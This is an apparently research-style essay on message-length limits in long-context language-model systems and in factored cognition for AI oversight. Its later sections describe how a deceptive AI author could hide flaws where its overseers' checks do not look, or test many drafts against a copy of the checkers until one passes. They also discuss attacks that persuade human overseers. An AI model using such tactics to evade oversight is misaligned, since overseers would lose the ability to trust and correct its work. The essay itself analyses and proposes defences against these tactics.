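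Xu and colleagues also tried *retrieval*, in which a search program picks passages that seem relevant to the question and the model reads only those. This raised Llama's accuracy on the key lookup from 0.15 to about 0.8. But its score on the open questions fell from 0.56 to 0.38 with the better of two search methods, and its score on the masked character fell from 0.18 to 0.14. A key is easy to search for, but the question "who is this character?" doesn't contain the words that would lead to the relevant scenes.

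### Parity and chains of facts

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested tasks they had already proved solvable with short messages. They programmed the order of communication themselves and told each copy of Llama-3.3-70B what to do, so the experiments mainly measure how well a model follows a correct procedure.

For parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones), a tree that merged one-bit results was the most accurate method at every length, and its lead grew on longer strings. A chain of readers also lost less accuracy with length than a majority vote among model copies that each read the whole string. Every method had all the information it needed, so the differences reflect how hard each copy's steps were.

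Adding more voters would not be practical. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each voter is limited to on the order of log N steps for a string of N symbols, the number of voters must grow at least as fast as 2^(N^c) for some constant c > 0. The tree also has depth on the order of log N, but it needs only N agents.

The other task used facts such as "Paula is the boss of Mary" and questions such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" Readers that looked up one link per round generally did better than a majority vote among copies that saw all the facts. The advantage was larger with more links, and larger with 500 facts than with 100. With four links, voting sometimes did better. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that in those cases the risk of failing in some round outweighed the difficulty of a longer text. For example, if each round succeeds 95% of the time, all four succeed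 only 81% of the time, so a model that can follow the whole chain at once more than 81% of the time does better without the rounds.

### One bad review or a majority of good ones

Schnabel and colleagues gave models collections of hotel reviews and asked them either to find a negative review among positive ones or to decide whether most reviews were positive. They first made sure that a baseline model could judge each review when shown it alone. The models were versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini from before mid-2025, and they answered without writing out intermediate steps. The models found the negative review far more reliably than they judged the majority.

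Tests with strings of zeros and ones gave a similar result. At a length of 200, no model did better than guessing at telling whether a string had more ones than zeros. The models received each string whole, and the strings fit easily into a context window.

Finding the majority among 200 reviews requires only a count, which fits into 8 bits, about half the capacity of one token. A separate reader could judge each review, and a program could add up the results. The models failed at a task that needs hardly any communication between readers, so message size did not cause the failure.

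Schnabel and colleagues suggest that the models are limited by how much information they can accurately pass from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They prove that this amount must grow with the text's length for computing a majority, but need not grow for finding a single item. The results fit that explanation. However, 8 bits are enough for an exact count at 200 symbols, so the failures mean that the models either can accurately pass on fewer than 8 bits or haven't learned to count exactly in a single step. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and Schnabel and colleagues say they don't know what causes the limit.

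In the programming task that went with the reviews, models read two chains of assignments, such as x₂ = x₁ followed by x₃ = x₂, and had to say whether the final variable had the value "a" or "b". They did much worse on this than on finding the bad review. The task is a special case of following a chain through a graph, which can require long summaries. But if the assignments appear in the order the program executes them, a running summary needs only the latest variable in each chain and its value, so this task may also need only short messages.

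Letting the models write out intermediate steps changed the results considerably. Steps written under a soft limit of 250 words helped a little on short inputs. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such limit, did very well on the hard problems, often using thousands of tokens and sometimes more than 10,000. For a list of 200 items, 10,000 tokens would be 50 per item. A model that can write this much can compute a majority by itself, but having a program do the count takes much less computation.

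### Recursive Language Models

In December 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab of MIT published *Recursive Language Models*, which they revised in May 2026. Their system keeps the text in a programming environment outside the main model, which initially receives only information such as the text's length and opening words. The main model then works in a loop:

1. It writes code that searches the text, cuts it up or prints a passage.
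2. The code can call other models on any piece of text, including inside a loop over thousands of pieces, and store their answers in new variables.
3. The main model sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and decides what to do next.
4. When it has finished, it returns an answer, which can be a stored variable longer than its own context window.

The messages here are the stored answers and printed extracts. The main model can choose new questions after seeing earlier answers, and a program can combine the answers without the main model reading them all. At *depth* 0, the main model can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can be recursive systems themselves. In the main tests, GPT-5 was the main model and called the smaller GPT-5-mini.

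Two of the tests use a benchmark called OOLONG. The text is a long list of questions, each with a user number and a date. The model has to label every question by the kind of answer it needs, such as a location or a numeric value, and then aggregate the labels, so nearly every line affects the result. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model instead has to find all pairs of users who meet some condition, and its answers are scored by F1.

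| Method, with GPT-5 | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole text | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises when its context is full | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive system, depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive system, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The scores on OOLONG-Pairs don't confirm that summaries must lose relations between distant parts of a text, because GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when it was given the whole text. The 32,000-token input fit within GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so no message limit applied.

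The summarising agent may not have written any summaries. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe it as reading until its context is full and then summarising, and 32,000 tokens might not fill it. Its average cost per task was $0.13, close to the $0.16 for GPT-5 alone. If it did summarise, GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, wrote the summaries, so a low score could be due to poor summarising rather than to the summaries being short.

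The length of the answer is another difficulty. With 500 users there are 124,750 possible pairs, and a model that has to write out a large share of them may run out of space. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab note that solving OOLONG-Pairs requires output longer than the context window, and that their system can assemble this output with code. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect the ability to write out a long answer rather than the ability to read the text.

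### A list of pairs from a table of users

The paper's appendix lists the benchmark's 20 queries. Ten are for pairs of users who both meet the same condition, and the other ten are for pairs in which one user meets one condition and the other meets another. Each condition depends only on one user's entries, so no query requires comparing the text about one user with the text about another, and a table with one row per user is enough to answer them all.

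For example, one query is for pairs of users in which one has at least one "entity" question and one "abbreviation" question, and the other has exactly one "entity" question. Suppose two readers have the following entries.

| User | Chunk A | Chunk B | Both chunks | Entity and abbreviation? | Exactly one entity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 entity | 1 abbreviation | 1 entity, 1 abbreviation | Yes | Yes |
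| 2 | 1 entity | 1 entity | 2 entities | No | No |
| 3 | Nothing relevant | 1 entity | 1 entity | No | Yes |

The only valid pair is users 1 and 3. Within each chunk, user 2 seems to have exactly one entity, so the readers have to send counts instead of yes-or-no answers. But they can stop counting at two, because two entities and three have the same effect on the query's answer. Each user then has six possible states (no, one or several entities, with or without an abbreviation), which take 3 bits. The most demanding of the 20 queries requires 54 states per user, or 6 bits.

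With a list of 500 user numbers agreed beforehand, a reader's message takes at most 3,000 bits, which would fit into one of the contract's messages. A program merges two messages by adding their counts up to the limit. It can then generate all the pairs from the final table.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab designed the queries to require quadratic work, and asked for a list of the pairs because a model could count pairs without listing them. The list can grow with the square of the number of users, but the information needed to produce it grows only in proportion to that number, since two users with the same state are interchangeable. In the 200-by-200 table of events, by contrast, every pair had its own bit, and no table with one short row per event could replace it. To test this limit, a benchmark would need to ask about relations that the text states separately for each pair, such as which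 user replied to which.

The scores at different depths suggest that the recursive system benefits from both access to code and calls to other models. On OOLONG-Pairs, it scored 43.9 without calling any other model, so access to code explains most of the improvement over 0.1. On OOLONG, code alone did worse than reading the whole text, and the calls raised the score by 20 points. A program can form pairs and add up counts, but it needs a judgment of what each question is about. When the open model Qwen3-Coder had no other models to call, it resorted to keyword rules for these judgments.

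Errors in those judgments also limit the final score. If each user's row has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, both rows in a pair are correct only 81% of the time. One wrong row can add or remove hundreds of pairs.

### Texts too long for the window

A third test in the paper, BrowseComp-Plus, is better for evaluating summaries because its texts can't fit into the context window. The models had to answer 150 questions, each from 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. The summarising agent scored 70.5, while the recursive system scored 88.0 at depth 0 and 91.3 at depth 1. OpenCode, an existing coding agent, scored 94.0 when the documents were in a file it could search.

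Each answer required only a few of the documents, so a short summary could in principle contain everything relevant. The summary-based system's score of 70.5 is consistent with this. The recursive system may have done better because it can search the originals again when one document leads to another. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5-nano, which wrote the summaries in this test too, wrote poor ones. This is less likely, because using GPT-5 instead gave comparable results in a trial with 20 questions.

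On questions about program code, with texts of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens, the summarising agent scored 58.0 and the recursive system at depth 1 scored 62.0. The original text is more useful for some tasks than for others.

### Newer models and deeper recursion

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and some of the weaknesses have already disappeared. According to Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, frontier models can now reliably find a single fact in more than a million tokens, so the majority vote that lost a fact in 100,000 words with Llama is weak evidence about current models. In the three researchers' tests, GPT-5 still lost accuracy on OOLONG at far shorter lengths, and the recursive system did consistently better than GPT-5 alone beyond about 16,000 tokens.

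More calls don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, the recursive system's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute the drop to syntax errors in the model's code, which recur in the calls it makes. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the newer open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, describes redundant calls that led to badly formatted answers, long delays and very high token use.

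How a model splits a task can matter as much as whether it can split it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose subproblems depend on one another. The model solved 38.7% of the problems alone and 50.6% as a recursive system, but on the mathematics problems the recursive system solved only 5.6%, compared with 26.0% for the model alone. When the prompt explained how to divide the problems, which results to store and how to check them, the recursive system solved 32.0% of the mathematics problems and 65.6% overall. Similar advice without the programming environment lowered GPT-5.2's overall rate to 28.6%.

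## What the results imply for factored cognition

Factored cognition splits a large task among workers who each see only a little of it, so the lower bounds on message length seem to limit what it can do. But some of its supporters want short messages, because a person who sees very little is hard to mislead.

### Why keep the messages short

In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano uses the term *attack* for a text that might turn a well-meaning person against the group they work for, such as a clever argument that sabotage is justified. Asking ten copies of the person doesn't help, because an argument that convinces one will convince the others too. Someone who is convinced may also pass the argument on by repeating it in their answer.

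His remedy is to break every question down until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. He defines a question's complexity as −log µ, where µ is the probability of drawing that question at random by some sensible procedure. A question that comes up once in a million draws has a complexity of about 20 bits. The scheme can work only if the questions that nobody splits further are simpler than the simplest attack.

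If the set of possible inputs is small, people can test it for attacks. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that testers who deliberately look for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ queries contains no attacks, but unsafe assuming this about a set of 10³⁰. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, every input a worker can receive, including answers from other workers, comes from such a small set.

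These sets are tiny. There are 10⁸ two-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000, so specifying one takes 27 bits. Specifying one of 10³⁰ inputs takes 100 bits. A 200-token message about the contract can be any of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, so nobody could test them all. The contract's readers therefore work under *high-bandwidth oversight*, in which a person might get 15 minutes to a day to read as much as they can. This gives up the check for attacks in exchange for capability, because people can apply far more of their judgment to a page than to two words.

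Christiano accepts that workers restricted to narrow inputs lose some abilities. A translator who has learned French from examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. If no worker is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translations get worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the group can still learn to use outside help, such as human translators, and if it is *universal*, meaning that enough copies of these restricted workers could become arbitrarily capable together. It is an open question whether they could.

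Sudden insights are also hard to divide among workers. A group can replace them by trying many candidate solutions, but this search might produce a candidate that is an attack on whoever evaluates it. Christiano therefore thinks the most interesting security question is whether *evaluating* a solution can be decomposed at low bandwidth. If the solution is a long document, the question is which of its properties workers can check with short messages.

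### The argument from bandwidth

A sceptic could argue as follows.

1. Each worker sees and sends at most b bits.
2. Some properties that overseers care about need more than b bits to cross a cut in the document.
3. The workers will therefore misjudge some documents.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because several messages may cross the same cut. In the 200-by-200 table of events, if the first half's readers must write before they know which pair of events the second half will reverse, they have to send 40,000 bits across the cut, one for each possible requirement.

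| Layout | Messages across the cut | Bits across the cut, at most | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 3,320 | 13 chains of readers |
| Tree with pairwise merges | 1 | 3,320 | 13 trees |
| Flat | 50 | 166,000 | 2 messages from each reader |

For the tree, we again put the reversed requirement in chunks 65–100, so that a single message covers everything before it.

The flat layout has more than enough total capacity, but one reader's message may still be too short. If each chunk lists all the requirements for four particular events on the left of the table, it has 800 possible requirements, and its reader can report which ones appear in 800 bits. If the contract scatters the requirements at random, each reader needs about 5,650 bits, which fit into two messages.

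In the other two layouts, 13 full messages can carry all 40,000 bits across the cut. Each chain of readers tracks 16 of the 200 events on the left and records which of the 200 events at the top must come after each one. This takes 3,200 bits per chain, and 13 chains cover all the events on the left. The readers go through 5.2 million tokens instead of 400,000. The bound therefore means that the task requires more reading, but it rules the task out only if each part of the document may send only one message.

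Each chain can end with a one-bit verdict, and a program can combine the 13 verdicts, so nobody has to read the 13 messages together. This is safer because an attack on someone who read all 13 at once could be spread across messages that are each harmless on their own.

Accepting some errors reduces the communication required. The next table uses the bound for INDEX to give the minimum number of messages that must cross the cut.

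| Chance of a right answer | Bits needed | 200-token messages | Messages from a set of 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | 13 | About 1,500 |
| 90% | 21,200 | 7 | About 800 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 3 | About 280 |

For this problem, letting the readers of the second half ask a question helps far more than lengthening the messages. They can name the pair of events in 16 bits and get a one-bit reply, both of which fit easily into 27 bits. Without a question, the amount of communication required looks prohibitive at low bandwidth.

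Christiano's workers can also pass on information without looking at it. A worker who sees only two words can hand another worker a pointer to a whole annex, much as Ought proposed for novels. Each worker still sees at most b bits, but much more information can cross the cut, because later workers can open the annex. The lower bounds on messages therefore don't apply to such a system. It is limited by the number of steps it needs and by how well workers who see so little can decide what to open.

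It is less clear how many of the properties overseers care about take a lot of work to check. A plan, a proof or a large program can contain steps that must happen in a particular order, but these ordering requirements may be few or easy to find.

### Documents written to get past the readers

Most real documents are probably much easier than the hard example, which is reassuring if the author is a lawyer who makes occasional mistakes. But factored cognition is meant for supervising AI systems that may be trying to deceive their overseers, and an author who wants to hide a flaw can choose where to put it.

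If a single chain of readers always records the same 3,320 of the 40,000 possible requirements, an author who knows which ones can put every contradiction among the others, and the readers will miss them all. If the readers instead choose at random which requirements to record, after the author has finished, they will detect any given contradiction with probability 8.3%, wherever the author puts it. Thirteen chains that divide the table among themselves would detect every contradiction.

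An author can exploit the readers' method without understanding it. Suppose the readers miss 1% of flawed documents, and an AI system can test drafts on a copy of the readers. If it tests 100 flawed drafts, each with an independent 1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Training a system to satisfy the readers could have a similar effect, even without any intention to deceive, because training rewards whatever passes.

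On the other hand, overseers don't have to accept a document they can't check. A reader whose chunk contains more requirements than fit in a message can report that. The group then answers "we can't tell" instead of giving a wrong verdict, and may send the document back.

Overseers can also require the author to make the document easier to check, for example by supplying a timeline that lists all 400 events in a possible order. Each reader gets the timeline and reports in one bit whether it violates any requirement in their chunk. If there are no violations, the requirements can't form a cycle, even if the author is dishonest. The timeline is about 1,200 tokens long, so giving it to 100 readers adds 120,000 tokens of reading, compared with 4.8 million for twelve more chains.

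The same method works for the contract with 60 optional features, where some clauses require at least one of three features. The author states which features the supplier will provide, which takes 60 bits, and each reader checks this list against the clauses in one chunk. If the contract is inconsistent, no list will pass every check. The readers don't have to find the list themselves, which may take a great deal of computation.

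This approach doesn't work for everything. The shortest error-free proof that a contract orders no excluded product can still take 5,000 bits, or two messages. A timeline shows only that the events can happen in some order, not that the order suits the buyer or that the contract includes everything the buyer needs.

### Splitting by question instead of by text

The bounds for a cut assume that workers divide the text among themselves, but they could also divide the questions. In the example with 13 chains, they do both, since the workers in each chain together read the whole contract but answer questions about only 16 of the events. A worker with access to the whole text could take a single event and check whether anything that must come after it must also come before it.

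Dividing the questions works well if the overseer can list them. A group can check 5,000 products one at a time without anyone remembering the whole catalogue, but the group has to read the text repeatedly unless workers can search it. Somebody also has to think of the right questions, so this method doesn't help with requirements that nobody wrote down.

Approximate answers have a similar limitation. The overseer can use them to estimate how many clauses favour the supplier, but an estimate that is right to within 1% can still miss a single hidden clause that makes the whole contract unacceptable.

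### Experiments with people

Ought tested factored cognition in relay experiments, where programmers solved mathematical programming puzzles from Project Euler. Each programmer worked on a problem for a few minutes, wrote notes in a shared document and left, and the next person continued from the notes. According to one participant, people spent most of their time catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually, somebody would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn.

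People worked in sequence, but reading time probably limited them more than the size of the notes did. Suppose catching up takes four minutes. With five-minute turns, each person adds one minute of new work, so a problem that needs an hour of work takes 60 people. With ten-minute turns, it takes ten people. If the notes grow until catching up takes a whole turn, progress stops. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against very short turns than against splitting problems in general.

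The recursive book summaries by Wu and colleagues at OpenAI were more successful. For about 5% of books, the summaries matched the quality of human-written ones, though they often read like lists of events. The project showed that people can give useful feedback on parts of a task that would take them many hours to judge as a whole. But because a summary can leave out a lot and still be good, the project is weak evidence about tasks where one lost detail changes the answer.

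Both results are old. Models that now call copies of themselves on parts of a text are far more capable, but they mostly work on questions with a known answer. Their scores measure how well models solve split tasks, not whether a person who sees only small parts could catch a model trying to deceive them.

### Can people split problems at all?

Some critics think the relay experiments failed because good ways of splitting work are rare and hard to find, a problem familiar to people who have worked in companies. Production lines show that people can split some work well, but someone has to find a good way of splitting it first. Factored cognition would require this for every subproblem, they argue, and a single part that nobody knows how to split could ruin the whole attempt.

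The critics give the example of a business owner who knows what a contract is for and a lawyer who knows how to write one. They expect the two to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer would, even if both are honest and patient. The owner doesn't know which facts are legally important, and the lawyer doesn't know which questions would reveal them. In the terms used here, each has to write a message without knowing what the other needs. More conversation helps only once one of them thinks of the right question.

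Critics also worry that the top of a large tree of workers may receive the most persuasive answers instead of the truest. This can happen even if everyone means well, if each level passes on the answers it finds most convincing. The worry is a good argument for narrow messages, since a two-word message leaves little room for persuasion. But narrow messages also leave out the context needed to recognise a real expert.

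Defenders reply that a tree of copies differs from a company because the copies share the same goals, so they have less reason to distort what they report. They can also work out a protocol once and use it millions of times, whereas a company has to train every new employee. Because the plan is to train a model on the tree's answers afterwards, the tree doesn't have to be efficient and could spend 99% of its effort on checking.

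The defenders are probably right that these differences matter, but shared goals don't remove the need to communicate. Alice and Bob cooperate fully in the proofs and still have to send the bits. Extra checking helps only if somebody knows what to check, and the owner and the lawyer find that difficult.

### Knowledge that has to be ready to interrupt

Another objection is that much of what people know may stay in the background until something makes it relevant. For example, someone might sit silently through a meeting until a colleague suggests an idea that she tried last week without success, and then speak up at once. In factored cognition, she would give her report at the start and leave before anyone made the suggestion, so she might never mention her failed attempt.

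A chunk's reader writes her report without knowing the query, so the INDEX problem arises again. She can't include everything she might later need to say, and nobody knows to ask her about what she left out. In the contract, the reader of chunk 83 would object to a 30-day delivery period if she heard about it.

One remedy is to keep all the readers available for follow-up questions. Whenever a reader reports an important term, the combiner sends it to the other 99 readers and asks whether anything in their chunks conflicts with it. Each reply is one bit, but checking each term against the whole contract requires reading almost 400,000 tokens.

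This remedy has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide which terms are important enough to send round, and the one that matters may seem trivial to its reader. The readers also have to recognise conflicts, and they may miss one that arises only from three clauses together. A person with the whole contract in mind might notice it, although people overlook such conflicts too.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

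*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) applies communication complexity to a different part of the problem. N agents, including both people and AI systems, consider M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. The agents have different information and may start with different beliefs. They exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them give estimates within ε of each other for every objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need at least order MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

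The hard case comes from Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. Each agent has a private number, and the objective depends on the sum. The difficulty comes from the number of objectives, the number of pairs of agents and the precision required. It doesn't come from relations between distant parts of a text, because a total can be computed exactly from the sums of the parts. For a plain sum, the agents could send their numbers to one combiner and get the total back, which takes about 2N messages. The factor N² therefore appears to depend on each pair reaching agreement separately.

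For one person, one AI system and one objective, an ε of 1% makes log₂(1/ε) less than 7, so Nayebi's bound is no obstacle, ignoring constant factors. The ordering problem can require 40,000 bits for a single yes-or-no answer when communication goes only one way. These results are reasons to choose a short list of objectives in Nayebi's setting and, for documents, to think about how workers split the text and whether they may ask questions.

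A stronger bound in the 2026 paper applies to a narrower class of conversations between agents with different initial beliefs. This bound grows with D, the number of states of the world that an objective distinguishes. For large D, Nayebi recommends that oversight concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety. An author who can choose where to put a flaw might then put it outside those cases, so this approach depends on choosing the cases well.

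*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other which action they currently expect to be best until they agree. They can exchange arbitrarily many bits, even on problems with low communication complexity, where some protocol needs only a few. People who just trade opinions may therefore need much longer than people who follow a good protocol.

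Human feedback is another narrow channel. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models it in two stages: people form judgments from what they want, then give feedback based on those judgments. Information lost in the first stage can't be recovered in the second. In one common training method, people choose the better of two answers, and *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that each choice conveys at most one bit. Sending 40,000 bits this way would take at least 40,000 comparisons. The paper also derives a minimum rate of communication between a person and a more capable AI system, but describes it as a prediction about how that rate scales, not a number anyone can calculate for a particular model.

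Other recent work studies differences in ability instead of message size. In *nested* oversight, a weak system supervises a stronger one, which supervises one that is stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes skill with Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 91%. In the paper's numerical examples, nested oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the top system is 400 points stronger than the original overseer, and less often for larger gaps. Longer messages might not help in these cases, because a weak overseer may have all the relevant text and still fail to see what is wrong with it.
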